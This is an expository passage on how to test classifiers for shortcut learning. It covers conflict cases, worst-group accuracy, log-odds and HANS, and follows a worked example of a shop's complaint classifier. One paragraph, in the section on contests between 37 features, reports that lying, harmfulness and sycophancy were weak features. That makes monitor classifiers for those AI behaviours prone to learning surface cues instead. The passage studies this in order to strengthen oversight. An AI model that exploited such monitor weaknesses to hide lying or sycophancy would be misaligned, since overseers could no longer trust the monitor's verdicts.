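Generated cases are easy to make but can take a lot of work to check. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) mixed sounds such as coughing with unrelated backgrounds such as a vacuum cleaner, setting the background 8 decibels quieter. Some mixtures contained unwanted sounds, like a siren in the traffic noise, and in others one sound drowned out the other. The researchers rated the mixtures by hand and kept 16,378 of 50,116, about a third.

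The typical flaw in test cases with conflicting cues is that one of the two cues is faint or garbled. The best-known cases in image recognition combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with the texture of an elephant. Many researchers concluded from them that image networks rely on texture and people on shape. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. Agreement among participants, on a scale like Cohen's kappa, was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures.

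On average, the convolutional networks' top answer was the category of the shape for 4% of the images and the category of the texture for 21%, so about three quarters of the answers matched neither. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the supposed texture often included the object's colour and parts of its outline. A network that chose "elephant" might have been responding to the texture, the colour or the outline.

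Even good conflict cases show only which cue the model follows when two cues disagree. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that this isn't the same as how much the model relies on each cue in ordinary images.

### Cases that are hard for another reason

A classifier can fail on a conflict case because it learned the shortcut or because the case is unfamiliar. In *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) separated the two explanations using handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. In training, each digit had its own small set of backgrounds, so a network could identify the digit from the background alone. One test reshuffled these backgrounds among the digits, and another used backgrounds the network had never seen.

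With four backgrounds per digit, a group of eight networks that averaged their predictions scored 42.1% on the reshuffled backgrounds and 67.6% on the unseen ones. A network trained and tested on digits without backgrounds scored about 94%, so the digits were legible.

Only the reshuffled images can be conflict cases, because a familiar background leads a network that has memorised its backgrounds to a specific wrong answer, while an unseen background leads it to no particular answer. The unseen backgrounds remove the shortcut but also add unfamiliar material, so the 67.6% reflects both effects. Developers who want to know whether a classifier follows a shortcut should rearrange familiar material.

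Hidayat also counted how often the prediction matched the digit that the background had belonged to in training. With eight backgrounds per digit, this happened on 26.9% of images for a single network and 16.3% for the group of eight. But the group got only 11.6% of the images wrong, so at least 4.7% must have combined a digit with one of its own backgrounds, and the rules agree on those images. Any randomly reshuffled test set is worth checking for such images.

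As another control, Abu Ayoub and colleagues tested the models on the target sounds without any background. Accuracy was higher than with misleading backgrounds but lower than with the usual ones. If background noise only made the sounds harder to recognise, accuracy should have been highest without it. The lower score suggests that the models had been using the backgrounds, though clean recordings also differ from the mixtures used in training.

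The cells can also differ by accident. If the shop's short complaints are mostly about broken goods and its long ones about late deliveries, a classifier that has trouble with broken goods will seem to rely on length. The developers should compare topic, source, spelling and product across the cells before running the test. They should also compare lengths within the "short" column, because if its complaints have 10 words and its thank-you notes have 45, the two classes still differ in length.

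A further check is to train a second classifier on data that include all four cells. If it also fails on the conflict cases, those cases may be mislabelled or too hard for that kind of classifier. If it gets them right, the first classifier's failure probably comes from its training data.

Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, made this kind of comparison for subject–verb agreement. They built an *ambiguous* corpus from Wikipedia, without the sentences that could help a model choose between the subject rule and the nearest-noun rule, and a *disambiguating* version of the same size that included such sentences. They trained each language model in two stages, always using ambiguous English in the second.

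When the first stage also used ambiguous English, the models scored 56.0% on CLAMS, a large set of artificial test sentences, where guessing would score 50%. When half of the first-stage sentences came from the disambiguating version, they scored 61.5%, so supplying the missing evidence does raise the score. But 61.5% is still low, so the 56.0% must be partly due to the models or the training method, not only to the ambiguous data.

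The study's results also differed between artificial and natural test cases. With German in the first stage, the disambiguating sentences raised the score on CLAMS, which uses artificial sentences, by 1.7 points but lowered it by 2.5 on MultiBLiMP, a much smaller set based on natural sentences. Yamaguchi and colleagues can't tell whether the cause is misleading regularities in the artificial sentences, distracting word associations in the natural ones, or the small size of the natural set.

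### Checking a ready-made benchmark

Using an existing benchmark saves this work, but different benchmarks can support opposite conclusions. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. These methods are usually scored by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the cell where the classifier does worst. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

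They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- *ERM failure*: a classifier trained in the ordinary way (by "empirical risk minimisation", which minimises average error) does much worse in some cells than in others.
- *Discriminative power*: different methods get different worst-group scores.
- *Convergent validity*: the benchmark agrees with similar benchmarks about which methods work, and agrees less with dissimilar ones.

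The third criterion needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues train one model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on examples from small cells, so that following the shortcut costs it more. They then compute

K = log [ P(labels | inputs, reweighted model) / P(labels | inputs, ordinary model) ]

for the test cases in the worst cell. A high K means that the reweighted model explains those cases much better, and so that the shortcut is a large part of what makes the task difficult. K is 2.39 for a benchmark of celebrity faces and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but close to zero for ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on image backgrounds. ImageNetBG fails all three criteria. An ordinary classifier does about equally well in all its cells, so there is little for a better method to improve.

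MNLI, the language dataset used to test UNMASK, meets the first two criteria but not the third. That verdict is shaky because the study included only two text benchmarks, so the verdict must rest on comparing K between text and image models, which Bell and colleagues say in a footnote isn't possible. They also stress that MNLI's creators never meant it as a test for shortcuts.

They advise computing K for one's own dataset, finding the valid benchmark with the closest K, and using the method that did best there. In their trial on eight datasets, this was the best of three selection strategies on four datasets and tied for best on one. The gains were often small. For example, on photographs of household objects from around the world, the method it chose had a worst-group accuracy of 59.3%, compared with 58.7% for the method with the best average over all benchmarks.

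The shop can't use this advice yet. Its training data fill only two cells, each with 5,000 messages, so reweighting by cell size changes nothing. The two models would be the same apart from random variation, and K would be about zero however heavily the classifier relied on length.

A benchmark's name is also a poor guide to what it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks, including some that score language models for bias against particular demographic groups. Scores for different groups on the same benchmark correlated much more strongly than scores for the same group on different benchmarks. The average correlations differed by 0.66 to 0.78, depending on the version of the analysis. The bias scores apparently reflected the benchmark's design more than the group concerned.

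### Tuning to a known shift

Even a well-built test loses its value if developers use their knowledge of how it differs from the training data. The standard example is VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about pictures. It is an existing dataset rearranged so that the usual answers to each type of question change between training and test. If most questions beginning "Is there a" had the answer "yes" in training, most had the answer "no" in the test. A model that relied only on the wording would do badly.

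Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that many methods exploited this reversal, sometimes without their designers intending it. To show how much exploiting it could raise a score, they wrote a program that did not use the image. It identified the type of question from the first few words and picked a random answer, favouring those that had been rare in training. It scored 83% on yes/no questions, compared with 73% for the best published method in their comparison.

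They also took an ordinary trained model and ruled out its first choice for every question. Its score on the yes/no test questions rose from 43% to 82%, but its score on questions held out from the training data fell from 79% to 44%. Similarly, if the shop's classifier used "it is short" instead of "it is long", it would get every conflict case right and every agreeing case wrong.

Two common practices had hidden the problem. VQA-CP had no separate validation set, so most researchers tuned their methods on the test set, which favored any setting that happened to reverse the answers. They also checked ordinary performance by retraining the method on the original dataset, where "yes" and "no" were about equally common and there was little to reverse.

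Teney and colleagues recommend scoring the same trained model on both kinds of data, using 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training set for the ordinary score. For future benchmarks, they suggest several test sets with different kinds and degrees of shift, so that no single trick works on all of them. The shop can do this on a small scale by setting aside some conflict cases until the classifier is final and always reporting the scores for the agreeing cells next to those for the conflict cells.

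## Scoring a classifier against each rule

Suppose the shop's developers have built a test set with 100 messages in each of the four cells. They run the classifier once and compare its answers with both rules:

| Cell | Kind of case | Answers that match "it is a complaint" | Answers that match "it is long" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long complaint | agreeing | 98 | 98 |
| Short other message | agreeing | 96 | 96 |
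| Short complaint | conflict | 30 | 70 |
| Long other message | conflict | 22 | 78 |
| All 400 messages | | 246 (61.5%) | 342 (85.5%) |

The classifier agrees with the length rule far more often than with the intended rule. Scoring it against the length rule takes no extra labelling, because there are only two categories, so if the classifier's answer to a conflict case breaks one rule, it matches the other.

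### The arithmetic for two categories

Three numbers determine both totals. The *mix rate*, r, is the share of test cases that are conflict cases. The accuracy on agreeing cases is a. The *conflict accuracy*, q, is the share of conflict cases on which the classifier gives the intended rule's answer. Then:

agreement with the intended rule = (1 − r)·a + r·q

agreement with the rival rule = (1 − r)·a + r·(1 − q)

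In the shop's test, r is 0.5, a is 194/200 = 97%, and q is 52/200 = 26%. The formulas give 0.485 + 0.13 = 61.5% and 0.485 + 0.37 = 85.5%.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the rival's lead, r(1 − 2q). The rival rule therefore scores higher whenever q is below 50%, and the share of conflict cases, r, affects only the size of the lead. Rearranging gives q = ½ − lead/(2r), so q can be calculated from r and the two totals. For the shop, q is 0.5 − 0.24/1 = 0.26.

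A classifier that followed the length rule exactly would have a conflict accuracy of zero. The shop's classifier got 52 of the 200 conflict cases right, so it may detect some signs of a complaint, or it may use something correlated with length, such as the number of sentences.

### One classifier, many accuracies

Here is how the same classifier would score on test sets with other mix rates:

| Mix rate r | Agreement with "it is a complaint" | Agreement with "it is long" |
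| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 1% | 96.3% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| 25% | 79.3% | 91.3% |
| 50% | 61.5% | 85.5% |
| 100% | 26.0% | 74.0% |

Each additional percentage point of conflict cases lowers accuracy by a − q = 0.71 points. The 61.5% accuracy therefore depends on the share of conflict cases in the test set as well as on the classifier. Reporting 97% on agreeing cases and 26% on conflict cases is more useful because the developers can recalculate the total for any mix they expect.

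*Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports results for an ordinary classifier on Waterbirds. The classifier scored 98.1% when the four combinations of bird and background were weighted as in the training data, 88.1% when they were weighted equally, and 70.7% on the combination where it did worst. On celebrity photographs, the three figures were 95.3%, 81.2% and 44.9%.

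The recalculation assumes that the ratio between the two conflict cells stays the same, as does the ratio between the two agreeing cells. If either ratio changes, the developers need a weight for each of the four cells. Suppose that after the shop drops its 100-word minimum, every message is short and a tenth of them are complaints. The accuracy would be 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 96% = 89.4%. The classifier would miss 70% of complaints and be slightly less accurate than a program that never answered "complaint", which would score 90%.

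### More than two categories

With three or more categories, a classifier can give an answer that matches neither rule, so 1 − q no longer measures agreement with the rival rule. Researchers who test image networks on pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture usually divide the number of shape answers by the total number of shape and texture answers. Kim and colleagues point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same ratio, 0.8, as one with 80% and 20%. The first network's answers match neither cue on 90% of the pictures. The ratio can also rise when a network gets worse at textures without getting better at shapes.

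Many of these tests also consider only a short list of categories. If a network's top three choices are, in order, rabbit, cat and dog, and the list contains only cats and dogs, the test counts its answer as "cat". For the convolutional networks whose answers matched the shape on 4% of pictures and the texture on 21%, the short list raised these figures to 20% and 30%. The ratio calculated from those averages rises from 0.16 to 0.40, although the networks are the same. It is safer to let the classifier choose among all its categories and to report the shares of answers that match the intended rule, the rival rule and neither.

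### Accuracy in each cell

Since a and q each combine two cells, they can hide a difference between those cells. For example, a classifier that followed "it is a complaint or it is long" would be right in one conflict cell and wrong in the other. The shop's classifier does badly in both, as it would if it followed the length rule.

Its scores there, 30% and 22%, might differ only by luck. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) use the Wilson interval to express this uncertainty in *meval*, a toolbox for comparing a medical classifier's performance across groups of patients. For 30 correct answers out of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 40%, and for 22 out of 100 it runs from 15% to 31%. These intervals overlap so much that the shop has no good evidence that the two cells differ. Both lie well below the scores in the agreeing cells, so the shop can be confident that the classifier does worse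 here than there. If the 30% score came from only 10 answers, its interval would run from 11% to 60%.

Real test sets often have very few examples in their conflict cells. In some of Delzer and Bender's experiments, the data used to choose between versions of a model had only two examples in each minority group, so a group's accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They think this is the most likely reason several correction methods gave erratic results.

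If the shop also splits its messages by product, topic and source, some cells will look bad by chance. Sutariya and Petersen correct for the number of comparisons and warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. Their toolbox compares each group with the group that differs from it in every defining attribute. That would be a poor choice here because it would compare the two conflict cells, short complaints and long messages that aren't complaints. A classifier that relied on length would fail in both, so the comparison might find no difference. The shop should compare short complaints with long complaints, and long other messages with short ones.

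### Worst-group accuracy

The shop's worst-group accuracy is 22%, from the long messages that aren't complaints. *Change is Hard* (2023) notes that researchers have long treated worst-group accuracy as the standard measure for this kind of problem. The measure's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the mix of cells. As long as the accuracy within each cell stays the same, overall accuracy can't fall below it, whatever the mix.

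Worst-group accuracy can be far below average accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) reports that models given ordinary training had an average test accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds but 60.0% in the worst group. The figures were 94.8% and 41.1% on celebrity photographs, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MNLI. On their own training data, the same models were at least 99.9% accurate in the worst group. Conflict cases that a model has trained on are therefore useless for scoring it, because it may have memorised them.

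Low worst-group accuracy can have causes other than a shortcut, though Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) call it "the signature of shortcut reliance" in *Generative vs Discriminative?*. On the CivilComments data, one of their small models had an accuracy of 88.6% overall and 0% in its worst group. It probably called every comment non-toxic, which would give 0% on every group of toxic comments, and 88.6% overall if that share of the comments were non-toxic. A second small model, which produces its answers in a different way, had identical figures, and the F1 score reported for both (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) is what a constant answer would give. Their pretrained BERT model can't be giving a constant answer, because it scored 93.0% overall and 44.8% in its worst group.

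Another of their experiments offers a better argument that the model learned a shortcut. They rewrote film reviews so that most positive ones sounded like Gen Z slang and most negative ones like Shakespeare. A model that was bad at reading Shakespearean English would do badly on all Shakespearean reviews, while a model that used style as a shortcut would fail only where style and sentiment conflicted. Telling these apart requires the scores for all four combinations of style and sentiment, and the worst-group figure is only one of them.

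In their results for the strongest correlation between style and sentiment, a GPT-2 model's worst-group accuracy was near zero and its overall accuracy was about 90%. If the four cells were equally large, one cell at zero would limit overall accuracy to 75%, so the two figures must come from different mixes of examples.

The lowest of several uncertain scores is also likely to be too low. If a classifier's true accuracy were 90% in each of four cells, and each cell had 100 test cases, the lowest observed score would average about 87%. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) gives an example using *prediction sets*, sets of labels meant to contain the true label 90% of the time. With a separate threshold for each group, the sets contained the true label 90.2% of the time on average across groups. The lowest of the four groups was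 still 1.8 to 4.5 points below that average, about the gap that chance alone would produce.

Chance couldn't explain the results obtained with a single threshold for all groups. In one setting, the prediction sets contained the right label for 89% of all images but only 51% of images of water birds on land.

Worst-group accuracy also leaves out false alarms. It measures how many members of a group the classifier gets right, and *Change is Hard* found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case *precision*. Precision is the share of messages called complaints that are complaints. In the shop's test it is 128 out of 210, or 61%, because the classifier also mislabeled 78 long messages and 4 short ones as complaints.

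Finally, each cell is an average, so it can change when the mix of examples in it changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a version of Waterbirds with a different mixture of species in the minority group. Most of the methods tested had notably lower worst-group accuracy on it. The shop's 30% on short complaints could likewise change if, for example, more of them were about refunds.

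### Failing subgroups inside a good average

Developers can only divide the test set by features they have thought of. Salaudeen and colleagues built OODSelect to look for failing subgroups without a predefined list of features. They train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data and record which cases from a new source each model gets right. The method then searches for a large set of these cases on which models tend to do worse the more accurate they are on data from the training distribution.

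The most striking example used 1,800 models that looked for signs of disease in chest X-rays. The models' accuracy on the old data had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on all 71,433 images from a new source. On a subset of 55,000 of those images (77%), the correlation was −0.60.

A search for negative correlations might find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues used separate models for the search and for the final measurement. The correlation stayed positive on randomly chosen subsets. It was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative correlations.

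*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), an MIT news article about this work, quotes the researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the best model on average could be the worst model for 6–75% of the new data. The percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Such a correlation means that better models tend to do somewhat worse on the subset, but not necessarily that the best model does worst.

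A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy models gain or lose. Since the overall trend for the X-rays is positive, better models must gain more than three times as much accuracy on the remaining 23% of images as they lose on the 77%, so the losses on the larger subset could be small.

The practical remedy is to publish the classifier's answer to every test case, so others can divide the cases in ways the developers didn't consider. Developers rarely do this. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results.

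### Mean log-odds

Most classifiers calculate a probability for each category and answer with the most probable one. Accuracy ignores how close the decision was, so a short complaint counts as the same error whether the shop's classifier gives it a 45% or a 1% probability of being a complaint. The *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), distinguish the two cases. They are −0.2 *nats* at 45% and −4.6 nats at 1%. Log-odds of zero mean that the classifier gives both answers the same probability.

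Averaging the log-odds over both conflict cells removes any general lean toward one answer. Suppose that being a complaint adds C to the log-odds of the answer "complaint", and not being one subtracts C. Length does the same with L, and the classifier has a constant lean b toward "complaint". The log-odds in favour of the intended rule's answer are then:

- short complaint: b + C − L
- long other message: −b + C − L

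The mean of the two cells is C − L, which measures how much more strongly the classifier favors the intended rule than length. With C = 2, L = 4 and b = 1, the cells are −1 and −3 and their mean is −2, so the classifier favors length by 2 nats.

Log-odds can also show that a classifier has learned more than its accuracy suggests. Suppose it gives most short complaints a probability of about 40% and most other short messages about 2%. It would miss those complaints at the usual cut-off of 50%, but a lower cut-off for short messages would find them. Sutariya and Petersen found a similar pattern in a chest X-ray classifier. It ranked patients about equally well in every racial group, but with one cut-off for everyone, its rate of wrongly answering "no finding" differed between groups.

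A few extremely confident answers can dominate the mean log-odds, and a classifier that is overconfident about everything will have large log-odds whichever rule it follows, so developers should report the mean alongside the accuracies.

### Several rivals at once

If the shop suspects that its classifier uses length, exclamation marks and the source of the message, building a separate cell for every combination soon becomes impractical. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes an alternative for language models choosing between two entities named in a prompt. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to predict the model's answers, whether right or wrong, from a list of features. One feature represented the correct method, and the others represented simpler rules, such as always choosing the entity in a particular position.

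They then removed one feature at a time and measured how much worse the regression predicted the model's answers. They call this difference the *drop-one accuracy*. A large difference means the feature explains answers that the remaining features can't.

A small loss from removing a feature is ambiguous, because another feature may carry the same information. In the shop's training data, "it is a complaint" and "it is long" always have the same value, so removing either would cause no loss even if the classifier used only length. The regression therefore needs conflict cases as much as the simpler scores do.

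### Giving weight to a shortcut, following it and failing

Developers sometimes judge a classifier by its internal weights or by the correlations in its training data. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, works out what this evidence can establish in a case simple enough to solve exactly.

Each case has a label, +1 or −1, and the two labels are equally common. The classifier sees two signals, each also +1 or −1. The intended signal equals the label with probability (1 + γ)/2, and the shortcut signal equals it with probability (1 + ρ)/2. Both γ and ρ are correlations with the label, so 1 means that the signal always matches the label, 0 that it is no better than a coin flip, and −1 that it never does. γ is the same in training and testing, but ρ can differ between training (ρ_train) and testing (ρ_test). The two signals' errors are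 independent.

A classifier that copies the shortcut is wrong on (1 − ρ_test)/2 of test cases, because the shortcut contradicts the label in that fraction of cases. The earlier calculation gives the same result with a = 100% and q = 0.

Li trains the classifier by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The classifier multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the sum. This output matches both signals when they agree, and the signal with the larger weight when they disagree. Li proves that the shortcut gets the larger weight exactly when ρ_train is greater than γ.

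With γ = 0.55 and ρ_train = 0.80, the intended signal is wrong on 22.5% of training examples and the shortcut on only 10%, so the classifier learns to copy the shortcut. Without the penalty, the weights would be ln(1.55/0.45) ≈ 1.24 for the intended signal and ln(1.80/0.20) ≈ 2.20 for the shortcut. The intended signal has more than a third of the total weight, but the classifier's answer always matches the shortcut because the shortcut's weight is larger.

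Copying the shortcut may be more accurate than following the intended signal. If ρ_test is 0.70, a classifier that copies the shortcut is wrong 15% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the intended signal. If ρ_test is −0.30, the same classifier is wrong 65% of the time.

Li also considers a perfect intended signal, with γ = 1. When ρ_train is between 0 and 1, the shortcut still gets positive weight because it makes the classifier more confident on most training cases, which lowers the loss. But the intended signal gets more weight, so the classifier makes no errors at any value of ρ_test, though it is less confident when the shortcut is reversed.

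| γ | ρ_train | ρ_test | Gives the shortcut weight | Follows the shortcut | Classifier's error | Intended signal's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.30 | yes | no | 0% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.70 | yes | yes | 15% | 22.5% |
| 0.55 | 0.80 | −0.30 | yes | yes | 65% | 22.5% |

Giving weight to a shortcut, following it, and failing because of it are therefore three different findings. The shop could establish that the classifier gives weight to length by showing that added length changes the log-odds. The shop needs conflict cases to establish that the classifier follows length. To establish that the classifier fails because of length, the shop also needs to know how often conflict cases will occur once the classifier is in use.

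The shop's labels follow the intended rule perfectly, but Li's result for a perfect signal shouldn't reassure the shop. In Li's model, each signal reaches the classifier as a single number, so neither is harder to learn. Length is easier to learn than the intended rule, and LaBonte and Muthukumar showed that an easier shortcut can suppress even a perfectly reliable rule.

### Contests between 37 features

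Researchers can measure how strongly a classifier prefers one feature to another. The experiment with Spanish code and English prose comes from an August 2026 study of 37 features of text, including language, hedging, emotional tone, lying and sycophancy. These features make 666 pairs, and the experimenters could write passages for all four cells of 663 of them. For each of these 663, they trained a classifier on two opposite cells and tested it on the other two. They then swapped the cells and repeated the experiment, for a total of 1,326 contests.

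The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the right features. The experimenters turned another language model, Qwen3-1.7B, into a classifier in two main ways. One was *fine-tuning*, which adjusted the whole model until it answered X or Y correctly. The other was a *probe*, a linear classifier trained on the unchanged model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a passage. The experimenters scored each contest by the mean log-odds over the two held-out cells.

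The results fit a rating system similar to the one used in chess. Each feature gets one number, its *strength*, and the difference between two features' strengths predicts how much one beats the other by. To test this, the experimenters left out one pair of features at a time, calculated the strengths from the remaining pairs, and predicted the winner of the missing pair. The predictions were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. When one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes.

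However, the strengths depend on the method, and the rankings for fine-tuning and for probes (averaged over the passage) had a correlation of only 0.63. A probe mostly followed whichever feature changed the model's average activations more, while fine-tuning was harder to predict this way. Fine-tuning was also easier to steer. When the prompt named the feature the classifier should use, fine-tuned models usually moved toward it, but probes barely moved. Exaggerating the losing feature, for example by making every sentence of a dishonest passage an outrageous lie, shifted fine-tuned models by about 3.7 nats and probes by 0.22.

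Leetspeak (writing "l33t" for "leet") and language were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest, which is a problem for training classifiers to monitor AI systems for such behaviour. If the lies in the training data also share a tone or a format, the classifier will probably learn that instead. A model may be able to recognise lies even when lying has a low strength, but it tends to learn other features when either would fit the labels. In a larger model with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuning gave all these safety-related features more strength, especially harmfulness, and naming the feature in the prompt worked well.

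The experimenters also added one of the two conflict cells to the training data. This moved nearly every pair 10 to 20 nats toward the intended feature, and in 69% of cases the classifier then classified the remaining conflict cell correctly. It consistently failed when the shortcut was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended feature. Training on three of the four cells therefore doesn't guarantee correct classification in the fourth, as was also the case with Dasgupta and colleagues' film reviews.

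A single strength per feature doesn't capture how the pairing of features affects what a model learns. The model learned mood when trained to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when the moods were swapped. When two features were about equally strong, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave the same answer to nearly every passage. This constant bias cancels out of the mean log-odds, so such a classifier can appear to rely on both features equally. Measuring its accuracy separately in each cell would reveal the problem, because accuracy would be close to 100% in one conflict cell and close to zero in the other.

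AI tools carried out most of the study's experiments, and the author spot-checked the passages and the main numbers but did not review the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The biggest worry is how the passages were generated. The experimenters matched their lengths in the test cells but not in the training cells, so length could have been another shortcut, although it predicted the winner of a contest only 53% of the time.

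## What accuracy at or below chance means

Suppose a classifier follows the length rule exactly, and the shop tests it on 100 messages from each of the four cells. It gets all 200 agreeing cases right and all 200 conflict cases wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. That is also the *chance level* for this test, the accuracy expected from answers unrelated to whether a message is a complaint. Yet this classifier's answers depend entirely on message length. On the conflict cases alone its accuracy is 0%, which guessing would almost never produce on 200 messages.

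Three very different classifiers would get the same total:

| Classifier | Long complaint | Short other message | Short complaint | Long other message | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows "it is long" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Calls everything a complaint | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Flips a coin | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |

### HANS

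The best-known real example is HANS, a test set for natural language inference that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models trained on MNLI answer "implies" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. This rule gives the correct answer when the premise is "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor advised the lawyer", but the wrong one for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". McCoy and colleagues also tested two narrower versions of the rule, one where the hypothesis must be an unbroken stretch of the premise and one where it must be a complete grammatical unit of the premise.

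Training on MNLI did little to discourage the word-overlap rule, because 2,158 training examples fit the rule and only 261 contradicted it. Of those 261, 133 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation.

HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, which come from 30 templates. For each version of the rule, half the pairs are agreeing cases and half are conflict cases, which makes six cells. McCoy and colleagues tested four models:

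| Model | Ordinary MNLI test | Three agreeing cells | Three conflict cells | Average of the six cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 97–100% | 1–3% | 50.3% |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77% | 98–100% | 1–2% | 50.2% |
| SPINN (uses a parse tree) | 67% | 93–96% | 2–11% | 50.7% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 4–16% | 54.7% |

The last column alone would suggest that the models were guessing. The cells show that they answered "implies" almost every time.

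Every pair in HANS has full word overlap, so a model that always answered "implies" would produce the same results as one that relied on word overlap. A high score on the ordinary MNLI test rules out a model that gives this answer to every pair, because such a model would score only about a third on MNLI's three labels. A model might still answer "implies" for all pairs of short, simple sentences like those in HANS, whatever their overlap. Ruling that out would require similar pairs with little overlap, which HANS doesn't include.

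BERT scored 100% in all six cells when the researchers added HANS-style examples to its training data, so the conflict cases were not too hard for it.

Among the word-overlap conflict cases, BERT got 39% right when the premise joined two nouns with "and", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

### Half the conflict cases right

Now suppose that a classifier gets exactly half of the shop's 200 conflict cases right. Here are four ways this could happen:

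| What the classifier does | Short complaints | Long other messages | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers at random | about 50% | about 50% | Answers match no rule, and retrained copies agree on only about half the messages |
| Always answers "complaint" | 100% | 0% | The count of each answer |
| Looks for the web form's headings, which half the test messages in each cell have | 50% | 50% | Answers match "it has headings" every time |
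| Follows length in five training runs and the intended rule in five others | 50% on average | 50% on average | Each run scores 0% or 100% |

The accuracy in each cell shows almost immediately whether the classifier always gives the same answer. Only the rule "it is a complaint or it is long" would produce the same accuracies here, and testing the classifier on short thank-you notes distinguishes the two.

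The headings rule and random answers have the same scores in all four cells, but the original held-out test distinguishes them. The headings rule scores 100% on that test because every complaint in the training data came through the web form, while random answers score 50%.

Developers can test whether a classifier's answers are consistent by changing something irrelevant in a message, such as the customer's name, or by retraining the classifier with another random seed. If the answers stay the same after either change, some feature of the messages is producing them, and the developers can compare the answers with other candidate rules. Running a finished classifier twice on the same message is usually uninformative, since most programs will give the same answer both times.

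A classifier's answers to conflict cases can also look random if it has learned both rules and weighs them equally, so that small details determine its answer. It would still score nearly 100% on cases where the rules agree. Another classifier might use the intended rule for broken goods and length for late deliveries, which separate scores for each topic would show.

A fifth possibility is that the classifier memorised its training messages and learned no general rule. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) cites earlier work which found that neural networks can do this even when the labels are random. Such a classifier would score about 50% on the ordinary held-out test, so one that scores 97% on new agreeing cases has learned something general.

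### Looking at single training runs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting values of the final layer. On ordinary MNLI examples, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the HANS conflict cases for word overlap, scores ranged from 5% to 55%, and from 0% to 66% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object.

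An average over these runs would describe few of them well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes them as two groups, one that made some use of grammar and one that treated a sentence roughly as an unordered set of words. It cites a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups occupy separate low-loss regions of the space of parameter values. But even the best runs scored only modestly above 50%, so the group that used grammar hadn't fully learned the intended rule.

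The split was cleaner in an earlier experiment with artificial data that fitted two rules equally well. According to McCoy and colleagues, some runs of the same kind of network strongly favored one rule, while other runs strongly favored the second.

Comparing runs also shows whether errors are random. On MNLI's 9,815 ordinary test examples, pairs of the 100 BERT runs gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average, and all 100 runs got the same 526 examples wrong. If each run had made errors independently, at a rate of about 16%, the runs would almost certainly have had no error common to all 100.

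The shop's developers need to see the score of each run, because the average agreement between runs isn't enough. If half the runs follow length and half follow the intended rule, two runs agree on either all the conflict cases or none of them, and the average over many pairs is again about 50%.

### Labels that measure something else

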